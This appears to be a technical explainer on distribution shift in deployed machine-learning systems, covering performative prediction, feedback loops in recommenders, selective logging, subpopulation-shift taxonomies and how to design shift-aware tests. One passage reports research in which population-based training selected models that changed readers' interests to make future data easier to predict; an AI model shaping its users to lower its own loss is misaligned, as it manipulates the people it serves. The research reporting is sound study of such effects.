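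*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that loan or job applicants may leave because they are rejected. Even a perfectly accurate model could then lose most of a group by correctly rejecting most of its members. New arrivals can also affect a group's share of users more than retention does. ChatGPT's early users were mostly men, but the imbalance had disappeared by 2025.

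### People respond to predictions

Users who stay may behave differently because of what a model predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution:

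$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. A performatively optimal model minimises this whole expression. A performatively stable model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ only has to be the best model for the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

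Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to an app that predicts whether students will pass a course. Suppose that when the app predicts a 50% chance of passing for everyone, 70% of students with good test scores pass and 30% of those with poor scores do. Suppose also that every 10 points the app moves its prediction away from 50% causes the real pass rate to move 2 points in the same direction. The table gives the results for students with poor scores, and the results for students with good scores mirror them.

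| Model | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate | Mean squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before launch | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

With repeated retraining, the app's prediction falls from 30% to 26%, then 25.2%, and eventually 25%, where the predictions match the results. The optimal model is wrong about both groups of students, but it has the lowest loss because its exaggerated predictions make the results more extreme and so easier to predict. It also gives students with poor scores their lowest pass rate, so "optimal" here refers only to the loss, not to whether the app helps them.

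Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change with the parameters or the data, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks if this ratio is below 1.

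When any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts it will be busy and take it otherwise. Each prediction produces the opposite result, so each round of retraining reverses the prediction.

The condition can be very strict in practice. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using real credit records from 18,357 people. They chose a rule for how people would alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the alterations were small and diverged when they were large. With the paper's settings, the theorem requires a sensitivity below about 0.02, and of the values they tried, only 0.01 was low enough.

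Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, a reasonable change because users respond only to the predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an online algorithm, which updates as data arrive, reaches stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This holds however the data change in response to the model. Since the road example has no stable model, this must be a looser kind of stability, such as that of a mixture of models.

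A developer must also decide how often to redeploy. According to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), deploying too often can shift the data so much that training never converges, while never deploying gives up the chance of reaching a stable model.

### When changing the users lowers the loss

In the course app, ordinary retraining ends at the stable model and does not reach the exaggerated predictions that would lower the loss further. Krueger and colleagues studied whether other training methods would lead models to lower their loss by changing future data. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Zero is the best guess for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, which lowers future loss.

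Ordinary training almost never produced models that made their own future data easier. Population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, often did when the population was large. Models that happened to make their future data easier scored better, so the method copied them.

A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. The simulation was designed to have these effects, so it provides no evidence that real recommenders change their readers, but it does allow a comparison of training methods. Population-based training reached high accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. Moving the models between separate copies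 of the environment, so that no model benefited from the changes it had caused, worked in the simple test but failed in the recommender.

A company makes a similar selection by hand when it tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the best engagement. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, but the same incentive would be present.

### Logs leave out what the system hid

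Logs can misrepresent users even when the users haven't changed. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the system shows or allows an item $x$. If the choice depends only on $x$, the logged data follow

$$P_{\text{log}}(x,y) \propto \pi(x)\,P(x,y)$$

A developer who knows $\pi(x)$ can correct for the selection by weighting each logged example by $1/\pi(x)$. Where $\pi(x)$ is zero, there are no examples to reweight, and collecting more logs under the same selection won't help.

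Suppose a moderation filter receives 1,000 comments mentioning a minority group, 100 of them abusive. It removes 90 of the abusive comments and 400 of the harmless ones. Readers see the remaining 510, and even if they report all 10 abusive ones, the abuse rate in the log of visible comments is only 2%. If the developer also counts every removed comment as abusive, the rate is 50%, when the true rate is 10%. Retraining on the visible comments would make the filter too lenient, while treating its removals as correct would teach it to keep removing harmless comments. To estimate the true rate, people need to check a random sample of the removed comments.

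*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this problem with the previous one. People respond to the model, and the developer learns the outcomes for only some of them. The paper gives conditions under which retraining still converges to a stable model. But convergence is weak evidence that the model is right when the log contains little data that could reveal its errors.

Recommenders learn mostly about items they already show. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on purchases. For most of the recommenders tested, this retraining concentrated purchases on a small set of items.

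### Loops in live products

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, comes closest to observing such a loop directly. In spring 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign to get people to bed, with short videos of 28 celebrities telling viewers it was time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender scored these videos higher for a random 10% of users until each had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after it ended.

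Luo and colleagues attribute this to selective logging. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it rarely showed them celebrity videos and collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity videos.

Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign very likely caused the rise in use. Luo and colleagues infer the role of retraining from later changes in the kinds of video people received, and from differences between users who had seen more or less celebrity content before. But someone who enjoyed a celebrity's video might also have gone looking for more. Freezing the recommender for some treated users would have separated the two explanations. The size of the effect is also surprising, given that only 18.5% of the treated group received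 a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

A live system can drift without visible harm. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a model that decides when to trigger shopping content. How often it did so fell slowly from month to month, with no significant change in engagement. The paper raises feedback loops as a possible concern but doesn't establish what caused the drift. To guard against selective logging, the system also uses a controlled 50/50 experiment, which keeps $\pi(x)$ known and well above zero.

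The best evidence suggests that individual users of chat assistants change less than theory might predict. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Individuals' messages became 6 to 10% more complex over time, but the changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones from the start.

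This seems to conflict with the finding that most of the fall in ChatGPT's share of work messages happened within cohorts. Differences in products and measures may explain the conflict, but so may users leaving. A cohort's average can change without any individual changing if the people who leave used the product differently from those who stay. Separating this effect from changes in individual behavior requires following individuals, as Hicke and Tomlinson's study does.

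Copilot users' requests also covered 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and topic at the end of their time in the data than at the beginning. OpenAI's count of tasks was cumulative, so it could not have shown a decline. Hicke and Tomlinson didn't test why the range narrowed. Users may have found what they needed, or they may have stopped asking for things that the assistant did badly. In the latter case, failed requests would become rarer in the logs, and the assistant's measured success rate would rise even if the model had not improved.

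## Finding out which kind of shift a model faces

The right fix depends on the kind of shift. Reweighting old data can correct for a changed mix of users, but it can't supply examples of a dialect that the data never contained, or update an answer that has become wrong. To narrow down the cause, the developer can compare the mix of labels and attributes in training and in use, then work out how much of the drop in performance comes from changed inputs and how much from changed answers, and finally train a new model on the data where the current one does badly. Each check needs more labelled data from actual use than the one before.

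### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues divide subpopulation shift into four types:

| Type | Problem in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label, but not in testing | Most waterbirds appear over water |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | Few recordings have an Indian accent |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | Few eyes are healthy |
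| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values in the test data are missing | No slides come from the new hospital |

They derive the types from a formula for the probability of a label given an input. They assume that an input $x$ consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as a bird's shape, and attributes $a$, such as the background. Core features have a stable link to the label, while attributes may not. Bayes' rule gives

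$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}, a)}\,P(y)$$

Both joint probabilities in the fraction split into a probability for the core features and a probability for the attributes given the core features:

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core term}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute term}} \times \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class term}}$$

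The core term stays the same by assumption. Class imbalance changes the class term, and the other three types affect the attribute term.

The Waterbirds training set shows how much a spurious correlation can matter. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on spurious correlations in image models, lists the size of all four groups:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
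| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

These counts match the total and the smallest group size that Sagawa and colleagues report, and their rule of placing 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background.

Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the bird's shape gives no evidence either way, which makes the core term 1. The class term for waterbirds is 1,113/4,795, or 0.23. With a water background, the attribute term is

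$$\frac{1{,}057/1{,}113}{1{,}241/4{,}795} = 3.67$$

and the probability of a waterbird rises to 85%. With a land background, the attribute term is 0.068 and the probability falls to 1.6%. But in the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background, so the correct attribute term there is 1 and the background shouldn't change the probability at all.

If a photograph is sharp enough to identify the bird by its shape, the attribute term is 1 even in training, because the background adds no information once the shape is known. A spurious correlation therefore does the most harm when the core features are ambiguous or the model hasn't learned them well.

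The formula explains attribute imbalance less well. If an accent is equally rare for every label, the numerator and denominator of the attribute term shrink by the same factor, so the term stays at 1. The model still does badly on that accent because it had too few examples to learn from. The formula uses true probabilities, so it doesn't account for sample size.

In attribute generalisation, an attribute value never occurs in training, so the attribute term is undefined (0/0) and the model has to rely on the core features. If the value does occur, but only with other labels, the attribute term for the missing label is 0. For example, if the training photographs include water scenes and horses but no horses in water, a model that has learned the training frequencies exactly would rule out "horse" in any water scene, whatever the animal looks like. NICO++, one of the benchmark datasets that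 Yang and colleagues use, has gaps like this because they removed from its training set every combination of attribute and label with fewer than 75 images.

### Measuring the imbalance

To measure how strongly an attribute $A$ predicts the label $Y$, Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

$$\text{norm } I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)} \qquad\text{with}\qquad I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) - H(A,Y)$$

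Here $H$ is entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, which measures how evenly the examples are spread over the possible values. The score is 0 if the attribute and label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Class and attribute imbalance are each measured as entropy divided by its largest possible value, so 1 means perfectly even. With two labels and two backgrounds, the largest possible value is 1, so the division changes nothing.

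The Waterbirds counts give a label entropy of 0.78, a background entropy of 0.82 and a joint entropy of 1.07 over the four groups. The mutual information is 0.54, and the normalised score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.538}{0.825 + 0.782} = 0.67$$

These results agree with the published values, although those values use different logarithm bases. Yang and colleagues list the mutual information as 0.37, using natural logarithms, but give the entropies in base 2. Combining them without converting to the same base gives 0.46 instead of 0.67.

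The normalised score can be low even when an attribute strongly predicts the label. In CXRMultisite, a dataset of chest X-rays, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another. The odds of pneumonia are therefore 81 times as high for an image from the first hospital, but the score is only 0.13. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is only 0.12 because pneumonia is so rare in this dataset. Even if the hospital completely determined the label, the score would only reach 0.38. When a label is rare, the share of each label at each hospital is also worth checking.

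The score also doesn't predict how much harm a correlation will do. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is correlated with blond hair, scores 0.11. MetaShift, in which cats tend to be indoors and dogs outdoors, scores 0.13. But standard models had a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% on CelebA and 82.1% on MetaShift. The smallest group makes up 0.9% of CelebA's training set and 8.6% of MetaShift's, which probably explains part of the difference. Yang and colleagues add that a correlation can mislead a model only if the model can infer the attribute from the input, which their measures don't test.

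These measures describe the training set, and Yang and colleagues define each type against evenly mixed test data, but a deployed model's traffic may not be evenly mixed. If 77% of birds are landbirds in both training and deployment, the classes are imbalanced but haven't shifted. A developer should therefore calculate the same measures on a labelled sample from deployment. A lower correlation between attribute and label than in training suggests a spurious correlation, while changed label or attribute frequencies point to class or attribute imbalance. A combination of attribute and label that appears only in deployment is attribute generalisation. Small samples can miss such a combination, since a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no examples of a group that makes up 1% of traffic.

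In Yang and colleagues' tests, existing training methods helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but did little for attribute imbalance and nothing for attribute generalisation.

### Where the classifications disagree

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) divides up the same problems differently. It treats the label as one attribute among several, and assumes that the frequencies of the attributes can change but that the distribution of inputs with a given set of attributes stays the same. Its three types of shift are spurious correlation, low-data drift (some attribute values are rare in training), and unseen data shift (some are absent).

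Coloured shapes can illustrate the types of shift. If most ellipses in training are blue and most hearts are red, a model may learn colour instead of shape. If only a handful of training images are red, that is low-data drift, and if none are, it is unseen data shift. Unseen data shift also requires at least two colours in training, so that the model has a chance to learn that colour doesn't matter. Similarly, a model trained at a single hospital has no evidence of how images vary between hospitals.

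*OoD-Bench* (2021), a benchmark of methods for coping with shift, uses only two categories, diversity shift and correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) explains that in diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, while in correlation shift, a spurious correlation from training has changed or reversed.

| Situation | Yang and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | *OoD-Bench* |
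|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute predicts the label only in training | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Correlation shift |
| An attribute value is rare in training | Attribute imbalance | Low-data drift | No clear match |
| A label is rare in training | Class imbalance | Low-data drift, with the label as the attribute | No clear match |
| An attribute value is absent from training | Attribute generalisation | Unseen data shift | Diversity shift |

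The main disagreement is over the last row, which Yang and colleagues count as subpopulation shift but which is domain shift under the WILDS definition. Wiles and colleagues treat unseen data shift as a special case of low-data drift in which the share is exactly zero.

The WILDS definition is more useful for choosing a repair. Methods for subpopulation shift typically give more weight to groups with few examples or high losses, which is impossible for a group with no training examples. The worst-group objective is still well defined for such a group, but nobody can estimate the group's risk from the training data. Existing methods fail on attribute generalisation, as one would expect if it were a different problem from the other three.

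*OoD-Bench* offers some evidence that a coarse division of shifts is enough for many purposes. Most of its datasets have mainly diversity shift or mainly correlation shift, and most training methods work better on one than on the other. But a product with both new users and a changed mix of existing ones may not resemble a dataset with one dominant shift.

The schemes of Yang and Wiles also leave out concept shift, because both assume that the link between core features and labels, or between attributes and inputs, stays fixed. If a shop changes its refund policy, the correct answers to some questions change, but counting groups may not reveal this because the mix of customers and questions can stay the same.

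### Dividing up a drop in performance

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between input and label. However, a developer can compare the old and new relations only on inputs that occur in both training and use. For example, old data contain no correct answers to questions about a product feature that didn't exist yet.

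They therefore define a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of an input in training and in use, its frequency in the shared distribution is

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ under the relation that held in training, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected loss under the relation that holds in use. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

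$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

The familiar-inputs term is large if the inputs found in both training and use are harder than the average training input. The changed-relation term measures the effect of changing only the answers while the inputs stay fixed. The new-inputs term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

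Suppose a company replaces one feature of its app and also changes its refund policy. Its support assistant now has these error rates:

| Topic | Share in training | Share in use | Share in $S$ | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old feature | 50% | 0% | 0% | 4% | none asked |
| Billing | 30% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Refunds | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| New feature | 0% | 50% | 0% | none asked | 26% |

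The overall error rate is 7% on held-out training data and 22% in use. On the shared distribution, it is 10% with the old answers and $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 30 = 18\%$ with the new ones. Of the 15-point increase, 3 points come from the change in familiar inputs, which no longer include the easy questions about the old feature, 8 points come from the changed relation between inputs and answers, and 4 points come from new inputs.

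A developer can use these terms to identify the kinds of shift, but should estimate the benefit of each repair from the actual traffic. Bringing the error on refunds back to 10% would lower the overall error rate by 4 points, while bringing the error on the new feature down to 10% would lower it by 8. The changed relation looks worse in the decomposition because refunds make up 40% of the shared distribution but only 20% of the traffic.

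Real inputs rarely fall into four neat topics. Cai and colleagues handle this by training a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from inputs in use. Let $\pi(x)$ be its estimated probability that an input comes from use. In the example, this would be 0 for the old feature, 1 for the new feature and 0.5 for billing and refunds. With equal numbers of examples from training and use, the procedure is:

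1. Calculate the model's average loss on held-out training data and on labelled data from use.
2. Train the second classifier on the inputs alone.
3. Average the losses on the held-out training data again, weighting each example by $\pi(x)$. This estimates the loss on the shared distribution under the old relation.
4. Average the losses on the data from use again, weighting each example by $1 - \pi(x)$. This estimates the loss on the shared distribution under the new relation.
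5. Subtract each of the four averages from the next to get the three terms.

If examples from deployment make up a share $\alpha$ of the total, both weights must be divided by $(1-\alpha)\pi(x) + \alpha(1-\pi(x))$. The method requires only enough labels from deployment to evaluate the model, not to train a new one.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data by creating shifts with known causes. The task was to predict whether someone had a job.

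| Shift | Main cause according to the method | Repair | Accuracy on the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, with education left out of the inputs | Changed relation | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Training data only from people aged 25 or under | New inputs | Collect data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under in the training data | Changed inputs, with a larger part from familiar ones | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

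The method identified the right kind of shift each time, and the matching repair worked. But the researchers knew what they had changed. A developer who sees a large changed-relation term would still have to guess that education was the missing input, or collect new labels if no such input came to mind. The relation changed because the population did, as with the British and American users who mean different sports by "football". People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education was not among the model's inputs.

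How a model represents its inputs also affects the result. Cai and colleagues applied the method to the WILDS land-use task, using each model's internal features instead of the raw images. For a standard model, most of the drop in accuracy came from changed features. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns features that make training and new images hard to tell apart. It lost less accuracy to changed features but more to a changed relation between features and labels, and was no better overall. A team that checked only whether the features matched would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

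Which kind of shift is most common may depend on the type of data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built WhyShift, a benchmark of natural shifts in tabular data (rows and columns, such as census records), and found that changes in the relation between input and label were the most common kind. One plausible reason is that a table's limited columns often leave out something that affects the outcome, as with education in the census example, whereas a photograph of a bird usually contains whatever determines the label. Reweighting is therefore a risky default repair for models that use customer or patient records, because it assumes that the relation between input and label has not changed.

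### When the mix of data is not the cause

A change in the inputs may come from a software fault instead of a change in users. If an app starts to record height in inches instead of centimetres, the recorded values fall by more than half although the users are the same, and the developer should fix the code before retraining the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating such faults from real changes in the population. The method reproduces both kinds of observed change on older data with known labels, then estimates the model's current performance and how much performance the developer could recover by repairing the faults. This is useful when labels from live use arrive late or never. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

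Data can also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the model's training data. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) demonstrates this in a simulation that compares a predictor trained on the original data with one that has full knowledge of the new data. The second predictor has no mismatch between training data and new data, but its performance still changed as the simulated shift grew, because the task itself became easier or harder.

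A developer with enough labels can make a similar comparison. Suppose a diagnostic model is 90% accurate at its original hospital and 78% accurate at a new one, and a model trained on the new hospital's own data reaches 80%. Only 2 of the 12 lost points are clearly due to shift. The other 10 reflect a harder task, unless the new hospital's model had too little training data to reach the accuracy possible there, in which case shift accounts for more than 2 points.

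Label errors can make it harder to tell which kind of shift a model faces. Wiles and colleagues treat label noise separately from their three types of shift. If 10% of the yes-or-no labels for a group are wrong at random, even a model that always gives the true answer will score only about 90% on that group. Giving the group more weight in training won't raise this limit.

Koh and colleagues found a case of this kind in New York police stop-and-frisk records, where the task was to predict whether a stopped person was carrying a weapon. Accuracy differed between groups, which looked like subpopulation shift. But training on the groups where the model was least accurate did not reduce the disparity, which pointed to noisier data for those groups. The result doesn't show whether the labels were wrong or the inputs contained too little information about the outcome. In either case, more records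 of the same quality would probably do little for those groups, and the developer would need better labels or more informative inputs.

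## Building a test that measures the shift

A useful test copies how the model will receive new data in deployment. The developer has to decide which data to hold out, what to compare the score with, how to score the model, and how many examples to collect for each group.

### Splitting the data

The test set should contain whatever will be new in use, held out from training. If a support assistant will serve new customers, the test set needs all the messages from a held-out group of customers. If the assistant will move to new regions or sites, the test set needs whole regions or sites, and if it will run for a year without retraining, the test set needs later months. A random split of messages puts the same customers in training and test, so the model can score higher by having learned their habits, as the oracle in LENS probably did. Testing on a later month doesn't fully solve this, because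 most of that month's customers may be old ones, so new and returning customers should be scored separately.

Koh and colleagues took several precautions to keep training data out of the WILDS test sets. For product reviews, they held out whole reviewers and deleted reviews whose text was identical to another's. For satellite images, they put no location in both the training and test sets, since a model might otherwise recognise a building from an earlier year. For code completion, they started from a pretrained model that had already been trained on some of the code repositories, so they assigned all of those to the training set. People who start from a large language model seldom know what its pretraining data contained, so the safest test data is text written after the model's training cut-off.

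Developers also need a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Koh and colleagues build this set with a shift similar to the test set's but involving different domains. In their task of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, the training images come from Europe, the validation images from Asia and Sudan, and the test images from North America and Australia. A standard model scored 77.1% on held-out European images, 68.6% on the shifted validation set and 51.2% on the test set. A shifted validation set can therefore help developers choose between models but still poorly predict how far accuracy will fall in a new place.

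With only a few domains, the result can also depend on which ones are held out. Koh and colleagues predicted wealth from satellite images of 23 African countries, and repeated the test five times with different countries held out. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual wealth separately in urban and rural areas, and took the lower of the two. The lower correlation averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across the five splits.

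The choice of unshifted comparison set can also change the measured drop. Yeh and colleagues, who assembled the wealth data, found a much smaller drop in new countries than Koh and colleagues did. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to their random split of the familiar countries, which let some test images overlap with training images of nearby villages, so a model could partly memorise those places. They defend the split by arguing that memorising will become a workable strategy in familiar countries as labels become denser. For a developer whose labels will stay sparse, a split without this overlap is the better guide.

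### Choosing a fair comparison

As in the example of the diagnostic model at a new hospital, part of a drop may come from harder data. Write $A_{P \to Q}$ for the accuracy on data from $Q$ of a model trained on data from $P$, where $P$ is the old distribution and $Q$ the new one. The usual comparison splits into two parts:

$$A_{P \to P} - A_{P \to Q} = \underbrace{(A_{P \to P} - A_{Q \to Q})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{Q \to Q} - A_{P \to Q})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

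Only the second part keeps the evaluation data fixed and changes the training data alone. To estimate it, the developer needs a model trained on the new data, and often no such model exists. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get an in-distribution score, which differ mainly in how many new labels they require.

| Setting | Training data | Test data | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New | New | Needs as many new labelled examples as the original training set |
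| Mixed-to-test | Old and new | New | Needs some new labels for training, and may understate what a model trained only on new data could do |
| Train-to-train | Old | Old | Mixes up shift with difficulty |
| Average | Old | All groups together, compared with the worst group | Mixes up shift with difficulty |
| Random split | Old and new, shuffled | Old and new, shuffled | Changes the evaluation data as well as the training data |

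They used test-to-test for none of their ten datasets, because the new domains never had enough data. Mixed-to-test was their preferred substitute.

A wheat-detection model trained on European images scored 77.1% on held-out European images and 51.2% on test images from other regions, a drop of 26 points. Some of that drop may occur because the test images are harder, since wheat grows more densely in some regions and overlapping heads are harder to tell apart. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model, replacing some of the European training images with half of the images from each test session (one field, on one occasion, with one sensor) and keeping the training set the same size. On the other half of the test images, this mixed model scored 63.3% and the European model 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points.

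The mixed model did much better on the same images, so difficulty alone can't explain the whole drop. The 13.7-point gap between the models is about half of the original 26-point drop. Harder fields probably account for most of the rest, although only about a quarter of the mixed model's training images came from the new sessions, and more of them might have raised its score further. But those images came from the same fields and cameras as the test images. Labelling other fields in the same country would probably have helped less.

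The results for single sessions separate the two causes more clearly:

| Session | European model | Mixed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (third session) | 48.9% | 73.3% | 24.4 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (first session) | 17.9% | 48.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (second session) | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |

A model trained on some of the Kansas fields did about as well there as on the Canadian fields, so nearly all of the loss in Kansas is due to shift. The Arizona photographs, which have strong contrast and many heads hidden under leaves, stayed difficult even after training, so even eliminating the shift would not raise performance there to 75%.

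A train-to-train comparison is good enough when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random. Koh and colleagues used it for camera traps and code repositories, where the held-out domains should be no harder on average than the training ones. It is a bad choice when the new domains differ systematically from the training ones, such as when they come from a new continent.

### Choosing the score

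Average accuracy is the right score if every example matters equally, but often some matter more than others. The wheat test averages within each session and then across sessions, because sessions have between 17 and 200 test images and the largest would otherwise dominate the score.

For camera traps, Koh and colleagues use macro F1, because the rare species are often the ones that conservationists most need to track. Macro F1 is the F-1 score of each class, averaged over the $C$ classes with equal weight:

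$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{2\,\text{precision}_c\,\text{recall}_c}{\text{precision}_c + \text{recall}_c}$$

Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 900 are empty, 80 show deer and 20 show leopards. A model that labels every leopard as a deer and gets everything else right is 98% accurate. Its F1 scores are 1 for empty photographs, 0.89 for deer and 0 for leopards, so its macro F1, the average of the three, is only 0.63.

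The score should also reflect what people use the product for. In code completion, accuracy over all tokens fell from 74.5% to 69.6% on new repositories. Accuracy on class and method names, which programmers mostly want help with, fell further, from 75.4% to 67.9%. The overall figure understates this loss because it includes punctuation and keywords, which are much the same everywhere. In the wealth task, the overall correlation similarly fell only from 0.82 to 0.78 in new countries, because much of it comes from telling towns from villages, which the model can still do in a new country. When correlation was measured separately within towns and within villages, the lower of the two fell from 0.57 to 0.45.

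Worst-group accuracy works well for a short list of known groups. It works badly when each user is a group, because the lowest accuracy among a thousand users may reflect one very unusual person. In the product review task, where the model predicts a star rating from the text, accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Koh and colleagues instead use accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which was 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%.

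### How much of the tail is noise

Each reviewer in that test contributed only 75 reviews, so the model's accuracy would be low for some of them by chance. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile accuracy would be 65.4%. The observed 53.8% is far below that.

It would be a mistake to conclude that chance explains 6.5 of the 18.1 points, however, because independent sources of spread don't add up in that way. Their variances do. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give the relation for $K$ groups, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the sampling variance of group $k$'s score:

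$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

If reviewers' accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a 10th percentile 18.1 points below the average implies a standard deviation of 14.1 points. Some of that spread is noise from measuring each reviewer's accuracy on 75 reviews, which has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 13.1 points, which puts the true 10th percentile near 55%. Noise accounts for only about one point of the 18.1-point gap.

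With only ten reviews per person, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at five right out of ten, or 50%, even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. A team that computed per-user accuracy from ten messages each could therefore wrongly conclude that the model works badly for some users.

Most of the low accuracy in the tail doesn't come from the reviewers being new, either. For reviewers who were in the training data, average accuracy was 74.7% and the 10th percentile was 57.3%, so being new lowers accuracy by about 3 points on average and 3.5 in the tail. The rest may not be the model's fault, because some people's text may be a poor guide to their ratings. One reviewer in the dataset, for example, complains that the colour of some shoes fades very quickly but gives them five stars. Checking this explanation would require a model trained on the worst-served reviewers, who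 wrote too little for that.

### How many examples each group needs

For a group with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent test examples, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, 100 test examples give a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,500 examples. The difference in accuracy between two groups is noisier, with a margin of about 11 points when each group has 100 examples.

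If a group makes up only 1% of traffic, collecting 1,500 examples from it by random sampling would require labelling about 150,000. Sampling each group separately requires much less labelling. The average should then weight each group by its real share of traffic.

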